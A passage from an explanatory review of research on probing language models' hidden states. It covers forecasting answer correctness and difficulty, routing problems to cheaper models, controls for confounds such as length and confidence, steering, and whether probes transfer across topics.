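The accuracy more likely stays flat because the probe mainly detects how hard the problem is for the model, which doesn't change as the model works. But hidden states must contain more than difficulty. *ROM* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's hidden states distinguish the endings of correct solutions from those of incorrect ones, while a classifier that uses only the words does barely better than chance.

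### Hard for people or hard for the model?

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated two kinds of difficulty. They used problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Each problem has a difficulty score calculated from the results of students who took the test. Lugoloobi and colleagues also measured each model's success rate:

success rate = correct attempts / all attempts

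They made 50 attempts per problem with the smaller Qwen models and five with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They then trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict each kind of difficulty. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the probes and for a baseline that uses only the problem's word counts.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
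|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, words only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, words only | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted difficulty for students much better than they predicted the models' own success. Noisy labels explain part of this gap for GPT-OSS, because five attempts allow only six possible success rates. They can't explain much of it for Qwen, which had 50 attempts.

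What is hard for students overlaps with what is hard for the model, but the probe's predictions also reflect the model's own competence. A probe trained on GPT-OSS's results predicted its failures better than the students' scores did at every reasoning setting. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the students' scores also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer. The length of the model's output is a worse guide to whether it will succeed, because GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

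### Why longer reasoning weakens the probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct. As GPT-OSS's reasoning setting rose from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 on the high setting, so they suggest that longer reasoning preserves the information but makes it harder for a linear probe to extract.

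These AUROCs are too uncertain to support much of an explanation. They are averages over three test sets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. On the high setting, GPT-OSS got 28 right, so the AUROC for that set depends entirely on how the probe ranked the two failures. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the overall average by about 0.17, more than the drop from 0.78 to 0.64.

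The AMC results are more reliable because they come from 2,975 test problems. The probe's correlation with the model's success rate fell by about 30%, from 0.58 to 0.40. The word-only baseline's correlation fell by about 40%, and a nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one. Since the baseline doesn't use hidden states, a change in how they store information can't explain its decline. The model's failures may become harder to predict once it solves most of the problems.

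The results on coding are consistent with this. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs would solve a problem. The AUROC was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved 14% of the problems, but only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS, which solved 77% to 79%. Word frequencies alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.86 on some of these models, so much of the forecast could also come from the wording of the problem.

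### Using the forecast to save computing

Even an imperfect forecast can help decide which model should handle a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options, made up of two small models and GPT-OSS on its three settings. For each problem, their system picks the option with the highest value of:

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

Costs range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much they matter. Suppose λ is 0.2, a strong model has a cost of 1 and a 90% chance of success, and a weak model has a cost of 0.2 and an 80% chance. The strong model scores 0.70 and the weak one 0.76, so the weak model gets the problem. If the problem were harder and the weak model's chance were only 40%, its score would drop to 0.36, and the strong model would get the problem unless its own chance had dropped by a similar amount.

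On MATH, a set of competition problems, the system matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS on its high setting at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it answered 28 problems correctly, as many as the strongest option, for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, it learned to use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was as accurate as GPT-OSS on its high setting and cost $0.34 instead of $2.40.

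These are the best points on curves that Lugoloobi and colleagues drew by trying many values of λ. Someone using the system would have to choose λ in advance and might save less. Still, the results show that a forecast can be useful even if it doesn't assess how the model plans to solve the problem.

### Can we do without labels?

*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate correctness without training a probe. The method is used after the model has written its response, so it doesn't predict in advance whether the answer will be right.

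At each layer, they average the hidden states of all the tokens in the response. Joining these averages from the first layer to the last gives a path through the space of hidden states. One version of their score, with L layers, comes to:

score = (1/L) × (length of path / direct distance − total turning / direct angle)

The direct distance and direct angle are measured between the start and end of the path. Suppose a two-layer model's path goes from (1, 0) to (2, 2) to (0, 3). Its length is 4.47 and the direct distance is 3.16, a ratio of 1.41. Each step changes the vector's angle by 45 degrees, for a total of 90, and the direct angle is also 90 degrees, a ratio of 1. The score is (1.41 − 1) / 2, or about 0.21. A straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 3) would score 0.

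Wang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to take longer detours with less turning, so a higher score should mean the answer is more likely to be right. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over seven models, for a second version of the score, which uses complex numbers to combine the distances and angles. "Token uncertainty" measures how unsure the model was about each token it wrote.

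| | Asking the model if it is right | Token uncertainty | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The path score did best in all four areas, though 0.64 is still a weak signal. The method also relies partly on labels, because Wang and colleagues learned that long detours go with correct answers by comparing responses they had already marked, on four of the six datasets they later used for testing. The pattern can also reverse, and a user without labels couldn't tell which version to trust. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, the second version had an AUROC of 0.77, but the first had 0.38, which means that it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

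### A good problem or a good approach?

A model's chance of success depends on the problem, its own ability and the approach it takes. Write V(problem) for its chance before it has chosen an approach, and V(problem, approach) for its chance afterwards. One way to measure what the approach contributed is:

benefit of the approach = V(problem, approach) − V(problem)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem, and a clever substitution raises that to 60%. On an easy problem, a clumsy method lowers its chance from 95% to 90%. A probe that accurately predicted success would score the clumsy method higher, even though the substitution was the better idea. A probe that reads only the prompt can't measure an approach's benefit, because the model hasn't written one down yet.

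Comparing attempts at the same problem holds the problem's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison and found that hidden states early in the reasoning could still be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Across different questions, hidden states added little to a baseline that already included difficulty.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused a Qwen3 model during a maths problem and had it write a question for a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. A probe then predicted how often the model would reach the right answer. It used the hidden states from before and after the question, both taken before the teacher replied. The two states together gave better predictions than either alone.

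Luo and colleagues report Brier scores that improved from 0.157 for the smallest model to 0.121 for the largest. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. But the score also depends on how often the model is right. If a model got 86% of its answers right, a forecast of 86% for every answer would score 0.120. Some of the improvement may come from the larger models making fewer mistakes.

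They then used the probe, together with a separate model that grades reasoning steps, to decide when to send a question to the teacher. The student model would have got about 51% of the selected cases wrong, compared with 21% when they intervened almost every time. Yet the teacher's replies corrected some wrong solutions and spoiled some right ones, raising accuracy in the selected cases by only 0.2 percentage points. Even when a probe correctly detects that a solution is failing, the model may have no better approach to try.

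### Can a probe tell when a solution is beyond saving?

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a partial solution's promise. The researchers had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solve hard maths problems, then split the reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens. At regular points, they had the model finish the solution 4 to 16 times from the same place. The share of these continuations that reached the right answer estimates V for the work so far.

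Here is an invented example with eight continuations from each point:

| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Best share from here on | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Subhnil and colleagues call a solution unrecoverable once the last row falls to 0.1 or below, which here happens at step 4. The dip at step 1 doesn't count because the chance of success rises again afterwards. They sorted the wrong solutions into three groups:

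- The model had almost no chance from the start.
- The solution began with a reasonable chance, but became unrecoverable partway through. We can call this a dead end.
- The solution could still have succeeded at every point they checked. They call this a near miss.

They first trained an ordinary probe to predict whether the final answer would be right. By the end of a solution, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. As in Afzal and colleagues' experiment, the hidden states added a little information beyond the text.

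If we used this probe to choose which failing solutions to retry, we would usually pick the wrong ones. For the larger model, it gave 81% of dead ends at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of near misses. In a random pair of one dead end and one near miss, it gave the dead end the higher score 76% of the time.

Another probe, trained partly on the results of the continuations, scored the dead end higher only 40% of the time using the same hidden states. Its training differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole change to the labels. But an ordinary correctness probe clearly isn't enough to determine what the hidden states contain about how promising an approach is.

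Subhnil and colleagues then tested whether probes could find the step where a solution became unrecoverable. That step usually comes late, so they compared the probes with a rule that ignores the content and always guesses the same fraction of the way through. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task never beat the rule in ten runs on 2,289 dead ends. Combining the predictions of five probes did beat it, but only under one of two training settings. For the larger model, they tested one kind of probe, trained to estimate the chance of success at each step. It did worse than the rule in all five runs, and its estimates were less accurate than predicting zero at every step.

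The hidden states may still contain information about whether the answer will be right. The labels are noisy because each point has only 4 to 16 continuations, and no one knows how well a perfect probe would score against them. In about half of the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the final step mistakenly came from an earlier one. A study with more continuations and correctly recorded states might find a stronger signal.

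Even perfect estimates of V would measure only how promising an approach is for the model using it. V is low for a sound approach if the model keeps making algebra mistakes, and high for a flawed argument that often happens to reach the right number.

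## Is the probe reading quality or something easier?

A probe often reads something easier than quality, at least in part. In the experiments with the best controls, the difficulty of a question and the model's confidence can account for much of what a probe predicts. Some signal often remains after controlling for these, but these experiments concern factual answers, logic puzzles, code or the next word of a text. The two studies of research ideas ran few of the same controls, so we can't tell how much of their signal is about the ideas.

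| What the probe may be reading | How it could go along with the label | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Harder coding problems tend to have longer descriptions | Predict the label from length alone, then remove length from the hidden states |
| Difficulty | Models fail more often on hard problems | Compare a right and a wrong answer to the same problem |
| Polish | Researchers with good ideas may also write better abstracts | Score a polished and a clumsy version of the same idea |
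| The model's confidence | A model may be less sure of its words when it is about to go wrong | Remove whatever the output probabilities already predict |
| Prior exposure | The model may have read the paper, its reviews or later praise for it | Use papers written after the model's training data ends |

Topic can mislead a probe too, and the test for that is to try the probe on another topic.

### Subtracting length

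Residualisation removes from each number in the hidden state whatever a confound can predict. To remove length, a researcher fits a straight line to each number h_j across the training examples:

predicted h_j = a_j + b_j × length

The probe then receives only the difference between the actual number and the predicted one. Here is an example with four ideas and hidden states of two numbers, with length in hundreds of words:

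| Idea | Length | Label | h₁ | h₁ minus prediction | h₂ | h₂ minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | bad | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| B | 2 | good | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | 3 | bad | 7 | 0 | 3 | −1.2 |
| D | 4 | good | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |

The best-fitting lines are 1 + 2 × length for h₁ and 1.4 × length for h₂. Length alone ranks the good idea above the bad one in three of the four good-bad pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. h₁ has the same AUROC, but it equals its fitted line exactly, so nothing is left after subtracting the effect of length. The same subtraction for h₂ leaves a remainder that is positive for both good ideas and negative for both bad ones, so a probe can still use that remainder to tell them apart.

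*Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a probe on 444 programming problems. The probe read Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of each problem, before the model wrote any code, and predicted whether its program would pass the tests. The AUROC averaged 0.931 over 50 random splits. Prompt length alone gave 0.754, but the probe still reached 0.911 with length removed.

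A nonlinear effect of prompt length can't explain the score of 0.911. Residualisation removes only linear effects, so the hidden states could still encode length nonlinearly, but Di Cicco also gave the prompt length to three kinds of nonlinear model, and none scored above 0.754.

Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Some hard problems have short descriptions, and a probe that detected their difficulty would easily pass this test.

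### When the confound and the label coincide

Subtracting a confound can also remove some of the quality signal. For example, if good ideas take longer to explain, removing the effect of length removes some of the quality too. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case.

Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks meant to test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe on the model's hidden states identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed from the hidden states whatever could be predicted from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They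 conclude that the probe had been detecting only the format of the task.

The drop doesn't support that conclusion. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a question's source and its label carry the same information. Removing the source means subtracting each benchmark's average hidden state. The three groups then have practically the same average, and a linear probe has almost nothing to tell them apart. This would happen even if the hidden states did represent the type of reasoning.

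The experiment does show that the original 100% was poor evidence. Any difference between the benchmarks, such as vocabulary, could have produced it. Subtracting something later can't separate two things that always occur together in the data. The studies of research ideas avoid the worst of this problem because their high- and low-rated papers come from the same conference.

### What can the question alone predict?

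A researcher can compare the probe with the strongest predictor they can build without hidden states, instead of subtracting confounds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) did this for 784 factual questions. The probe used Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state before the model answered to predict whether the answer would be correct. Four baselines made the same prediction from the question and facts about it.

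| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting failure | 70.0% |
| Word frequencies | 76.7% |
| Simple features such as length, years and capital letters | 77.3% |
| Simple features and subject area | 77.9% |
| Simple features, subject area and expected difficulty | 80.0% |
| Probe | 82.4% |

The probe beats always predicting failure by 12.4 points, but it beats the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise. That baseline is demanding because it includes a label, assigned in advance, for whether each idea is well-known, obscure, or too recent for the model to have learned about.

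On Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's probe beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, two other collections of trivia questions. The leads for Qwen3-1.7B were only 4.4 and 9.6 points. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, because a Qwen model larger than the Llama one had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. Whether correctness probes appear to detect anything beyond features of the question can therefore depend on which model and which set of questions are tested.

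### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A probe can score well at predicting whether a program is correct without access to the program. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a probe given only the programming problem reached an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen3-Coder, matching a probe on the model's hidden states as the model judged the finished program. But among programs for the same problem, the best signal for telling right from wrong was the model's output confidence, which reached an AUROC of only 0.629. A high score across many problems may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can compare two solutions.

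*Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* (2025) uses the stricter comparison, contrasting correct and incorrect programs for the same task to find a direction for correctness in each of four models.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin tests both kinds of comparison. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is looped, meaning it runs its layers several times for every token. It solved logic puzzles while a probe read the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Kirin used only solutions that hadn't yet stated an answer.

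On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. That looks like a large advantage, but deep proofs and long prompts go wrong more often, and the confidence baseline had no access to either. Kirin therefore wrote a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the length of the proof:

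| Second set of puzzles | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| Both together | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states improved the baseline by 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the improvement could be due to chance. Two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons, so this result doesn't show that the probe mostly reads difficulty. Kirin makes no claim about how much of the hidden states' information is difficulty.

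Comparing solutions to the same puzzle gives a clearer result, because the puzzle's difficulty can't explain the probe's success. Kirin used 73 such pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution. The probe scored the right solution higher in 74% of pairs, while predictions based on confidence and facts about the puzzle favored it in 52%.

The probe may still be detecting something other than sound reasoning. A classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right solution 75% of the time, so the hidden states weren't needed. The probe was right in 76% of pairs where the wrong solution would go on to state its answer sooner than the right one, but in only 52% of the others, which suggests that it may detect when a model is about to answer too soon. On school mathematics problems, the probe was right in only 53% of 253 pairs, which could be chance.

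For research ideas, the equivalent would be to compare competing proposals for the same problem. A probe trained on papers about many problems can do well by learning which problems reviewers like. It may then be useless for choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

### The model's confidence

Hidden states eventually determine the model's output, so a probe may be repeating something that anyone could read from the output probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how often this happens with a probe that predicts something far more basic than quality. It predicts the model's loss on each token of a text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability:

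loss = −log(probability of the actual next token)

Carmichael measured confidence as the highest probability that the model gave to any token. The test is a partial correlation. Carmichael ranked the tokens by the probe's score and by their loss, subtracted from each ranking the part predicted by confidence and the overall size of the hidden state, and correlated the remainders.

In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the first set of controls reduced the correlation between the probe's scores and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. It fell to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for how widely the model had spread its probabilities. Across 14 models, the first set of controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, with a range from 44% to 76%. The remaining correlation varied widely across models. Some remained in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but it was close to the noise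 level in those with 3 and 8 billion.

We shouldn't expect the same percentage for a probe of idea quality. Confidence and loss are closely related by definition, since a model that gives one token a 99% probability will usually have a low loss. A model's confidence in the next word of an abstract has no such link to reviewers' opinions of the paper. A better control for ideas would use the probabilities the model gives to each possible rating, as Girrbach and colleagues did for chatbot responses, and measure what the hidden states add to them.

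### Polish and prior exposure

SciBERT performs close to the larger model, so it is unclear how much of the signal in ICLR abstracts comes from polished writing. A direct test would be to write up one idea twice with the same content, once well and once clumsily, and compare the probe's scores. If they differ as much as the scores of a highly rated paper and a poorly rated one, the probe is of little use for judging ideas. No one appears to have run this test on a probe for research ideas.

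Another approach is to make the writing uniform before probing. RINoBench's condensed descriptions should remove many differences in style and length, but a claim that sounded confident in the paper may still sound confident in the description.

A probe could also predict the reviewers' scores from what the model learned in training about a paper's reputation. If the training data includes web pages collected after the conference, it may contain ICLR's public reviews and later papers that praise or criticise the work.

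If a study uses papers written after the model's training data ends to address this, a probe may succeed by detecting when a paper was written instead of how good its idea is. In Kazei's set of questions, a classifier could tell from the text, with about 95% accuracy, whether a question was about recent events. If nearly all the questions that a model gets right are about older events, a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting that difference. Kazei therefore included obscure older questions, which the model had probably encountered in training but still got wrong two thirds of the time. Old papers that attracted little attention could serve the same purpose in a study of ideas.

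The date a model's training data ends is also hard to determine. Of the 488 questions that Kazei classed as too recent, 107 had answers that were already true before the stated cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B did better on recent science questions than on older ones, apparently because its later training included some facts about technology companies.

Xu and colleagues chose an older model to reduce the risk that its training data included the papers' reviews. The best evidence that such exposure doesn't explain most of their result comes from SciBERT, which dates from 2019 and can't have been trained on reviews of papers submitted to a 2023 conference.

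Schopf and colleagues have no such safeguard. The ideas they used come from ICLR 2022 and 2023, and the open models they probed all came out in 2024 or later, so the models may have been trained on those ideas. That can't have helped the probes much, though, since they scored only slightly above guessing.

### What shuffled labels can and cannot catch

Hewitt and Liang's control task, which retrains a probe on shuffled labels, can show that a probe is memorising, but not that it relies on a confound such as length, difficulty or polish. Shuffling removes the labels' correlation with these confounds as well as with quality, so a probe that detects only length will still pass.

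When Qwen3-4B's first program failed in Di Cicco's experiment, the model received the error message and tried again. Di Cicco measured how the model's hidden state changed from the first prompt to the second, then compared the average change before successful repairs with the average change before failed ones. The distance between the two averages was 9.76. When Di Cicco shuffled the success and failure labels 1,000 times, the distance averaged 3.64 and never exceeded 6.58.

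The hidden states differed between successful and failed repairs, but so did three measurable features of the repair context. When Di Cicco removed the effect of those features by residualisation, nearly all of the difference in hidden states disappeared. The original difference is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that hidden states reveal whether the model has understood its mistake.

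*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found another problem that testing with shuffled labels doesn't detect. Its probes predicted whether a piece of reasoning was valid, and their accuracy fell to chance when the labels were random, as it should. But with the real labels, the probes did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, on the cases the model had misjudged. This would happen if the probes were reading the model's judgment of the reasoning rather than whether the reasoning was valid. A probe for idea quality could have the same fault, in which case it would look accurate on ideas the model already judges correctly and mislead us on the others, where we would most want its help.

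### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model has to keep track of the order of the words, so a probe might be able to read an abstract's length even if length had no influence on the model's rating of it. To test whether a direction matters, researchers push the hidden state along it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. If the model uses the information, its output should change in the way the direction predicts.

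Kazei pushed the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B along two directions. The first separated questions the model refused from questions it got wrong. Pushing along it by about 0.9 times the size of the hidden state raised the share of wrong answers that opened like a refusal from 10% to 97%, although only 30% became full refusals. Pushing in reverse stopped the refusals, and most became wrong answers. The second direction was for correctness, and pushing along it had no comparable effect. Kazei's explanation is that a model can always open with a refusal, but a push can't supply a fact the model doesn't have.

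Other attempts to control correctness have had mixed results. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently improved the looped model's answers. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, because pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. But *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports a direction that can make code either more or less correct, in two models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

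If pushing a hidden state along the probe's direction doesn't have the expected effect on the output, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the information, since the push may have been too small or at the wrong layer. A successful push needs a control, because any large change to a hidden state will alter the output somehow. Sahoo and colleagues compared their directions for types of reasoning with 20 random directions of the same size, and five of the random ones did at least as well.

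No one appears to have intervened on a direction for idea quality. The method of Schopf and colleagues changes what the model writes by adding the probe's output to the text, so we can't tell whether the model would have used the direction without that addition.

Researchers could push the hidden states along the direction while the model rates an idea. The rating should rise more than it does for random pushes, and more than it does for pushes towards longer or more positive text. They could also remove the direction and check whether the model's ratings agree less with those of reviewers, but this test requires a model whose ratings already agree with reviewers' ratings. The scores Llama-2-7B generated were almost unrelated to the reviewers' scores even after fine-tuning, so removing a direction could hardly reduce that agreement.

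### The controls in the two idea studies

| Control | Xu and colleagues (review scores) | Schopf and colleagues (novelty) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None reported | A model condensed every paper into a short description |
| Competing proposals for the same problem | None reported | None reported |
| Polish | Comparison with smaller language models | The same condensed descriptions |
| Output confidence | Comparison with written scores only | Comparison with written verdicts only |
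| Prior exposure | An older model | None reported |
| Shuffled labels | None reported | None reported |
| Intervention on the direction | None reported | None reported |

Several of the missing controls would be easy to run. A researcher could regress the review scores on each abstract's length, sentence count and vocabulary without using a language model, and could regress the same features out of the hidden states in minutes. Konan and colleagues successfully predicted acceptance from similar features, which suggests that the regression on review scores could be a strong baseline.

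## Does a probe trained on one topic work on another?

A probe trained on one topic often works on a related one, though usually less well than a probe trained on the new topic. Transfer tends to fail when the new task needs several steps of reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia also predicted which questions about cities a model would get right, but did little better than chance on math word problems.

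Two teams have trained probes on research ideas, but neither tested its probe on a field left out of training. However, the details Xu and colleagues published show that differences between broad research areas explain very little of their probe's success.

### How a probe can mistake topic for quality

Suppose a collection has ten vision papers and ten robotics papers, and reviewers liked most of the vision papers but few of the robotics ones. A probe that detects only the topic might score every vision paper 0.8 and every robotics paper 0.2.

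| Topic | Good papers | Bad papers | Probe's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 8 | 2 | 0.8 for all | 0.50 |
| Robotics | 2 | 8 | 0.2 for all | 0.50 |
| Both together | 10 | 10 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.80 |

The ten good and ten bad papers form 100 good-bad pairs. In 64 of them (8 × 8), the good paper is about vision and the bad one is about robotics, so the probe ranks them correctly. In four (2 × 2), it ranks them the wrong way round. The other 32 pairs come from a single topic and are tied, and a tie counts as half:

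AUROC = (64 + 32/2) / 100 = 0.80

This probe would pass an ordinary test, in which researchers split the papers at random. Both topics would then appear in the training set and the test set, so the probe would score well on both topics.

Computing the AUROC within each topic would expose the problem. A stricter test is to train the probe without one topic and then test it on that topic. A probe could learn to give higher scores to vision papers with large experiments and to robotics papers with working hardware. It would then rank papers well within both topics, but what it learned might not help it rank theory papers.

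Two comparisons make a transfer result easier to interpret. A probe trained on the left-out topic itself shows how much information a probe can find there. A classifier that uses only the words, trained and tested on the same topics as the original probe, shows how much of the transfer is possible without hidden states. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examines published probing results, calls the classifier's score the transfer floor.

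The risk is real because topic is easy to read from hidden states. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B as it finished answering questions from seven datasets. When they plotted these states in two dimensions, most of the datasets formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was less prominent.

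### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed one direction from the trivia questions in TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other question sets. Three covered facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won an Olympic event. The other two were simple arithmetic, such as 5 plus 2, and the GSM8K word problems.

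The table compares the direction with the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a text classifier, using AUROCs averaged over the six models. The classifier was trained on the same trivia results, but its input was a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model.

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
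| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the hidden-state probe on trivia, so a test on trivia alone would have suggested that hidden states add nothing. The classifier lost that lead on every other dataset except GSM8K, where no method worked. It had probably learned which kinds of trivia the models get wrong, which doesn't help with arithmetic.

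Two results differ from the averages. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success at arithmetic better than the direction did (AUROC 0.91 vs. 0.84). For Qwen2.5-7B, the text classifier did better than the direction on Olympic medals (0.62 vs. 0.59).

About 160 trivia questions were enough to learn a direction with robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. On GSM8K, adding more trivia never helped. The hidden states did contain some information about success on GSM8K, because directions learned from GSM8K sorted its problems into successes and failures with an average accuracy of 66%. Directions learned from trivia had an accuracy of 50%, which is what guessing would get if, as appears to be the case, these accuracies give successes and failures equal weight.

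A direction can also rank questions well on a new subject but fail at yes-or-no forecasts. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues kept the cutoff that worked for trivia, its accuracy on cities was 50%, compared with 77% for a direction and cutoff learned from cities. The city questions as a group are probably shifted along the trivia direction, so nearly all of them fall on the same side of the old cutoff. A few labelled examples from the new subject might be enough to correct the cutoff.

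Training on the other sets worked less reliably than training on trivia. The directions learned from them were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and birth years, and their performance on other sets varied. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that a narrow set contains its own cues that happen to correlate with correct answers, and that a varied set has fewer of them.

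### What the trivia direction may be reading

Some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions lay further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing the direction. This helps explain why these questions lie towards that end, but not why they lie further along than the other failures. The researchers conclude that the direction also reflects the model's confidence.

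A probe's score may reflect how familiar the model is with the subject of the question. In the birth-year set, the correct answers that scored highest for Mistral 7B were those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma models that separate familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones, and changing them affected whether the model refused to answer. Familiarity would help predict success on questions about trivia, cities and birth years, but it would be little help in predicting success on a word problem about how many clips Natalia sold in May.

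A probe that measures familiarity would be a poor guide to research ideas, because it could favour ideas that resemble well-known work over new ones.

### From one essay question to another

Essay grading is closer to judging ideas, because the labels are human scores for something another person wrote. Chi and colleagues used essays on eight questions and tested their probes on each one after training on the other seven. They measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa:

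κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the scores) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

Suppose a human scores four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a probe scores them 1, 3, 2 and 4. The average squared gap is 0.5, and pairing the scores at random would give an average of 2.5, so κ is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. If the probe scored every essay one point higher, the ranking would stay the same, but κ would fall to 0.57. Kappa is lower when a probe's scores are all too high or too low for a new question, while AUROC and Spearman correlation are unaffected by such a shift.

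The average κ was 0.65 for both Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.62 for the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For Llama-2-7B, κ ranged from 0.56 on the seventh question to 0.70 on the fifth. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from whichever attention head did best on the test essays, but clearly much of what a probe learns from one essay question carries over to another.

Training on more topics did not always help. When Chi and colleagues removed the seventh question from the training data, agreement (κ) rose for most of the traits and questions they checked. The biggest change was on the eighth question, where agreement on writing conventions improved by 23%.

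On a new essay question, linear probes outperformed nonlinear ones mostly on certain traits. With Qwen3-8B, the two kinds did about equally well on the overall grade, but for organisation, κ was 0.59 for the linear probe and 0.30 for the nonlinear one.

Chi and colleagues then computed a separate direction for each question and trait, and compared the directions by their cosine:

cosine = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

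Here u · v is the sum of the products of the two directions' corresponding weights, and |u| and |v| are the directions' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For an essay's language and its narrative quality, directions from different questions were usually similar, with cosines above 0.7. The directions for some other traits varied much more. The researchers note that a trait such as content depends more on the question.

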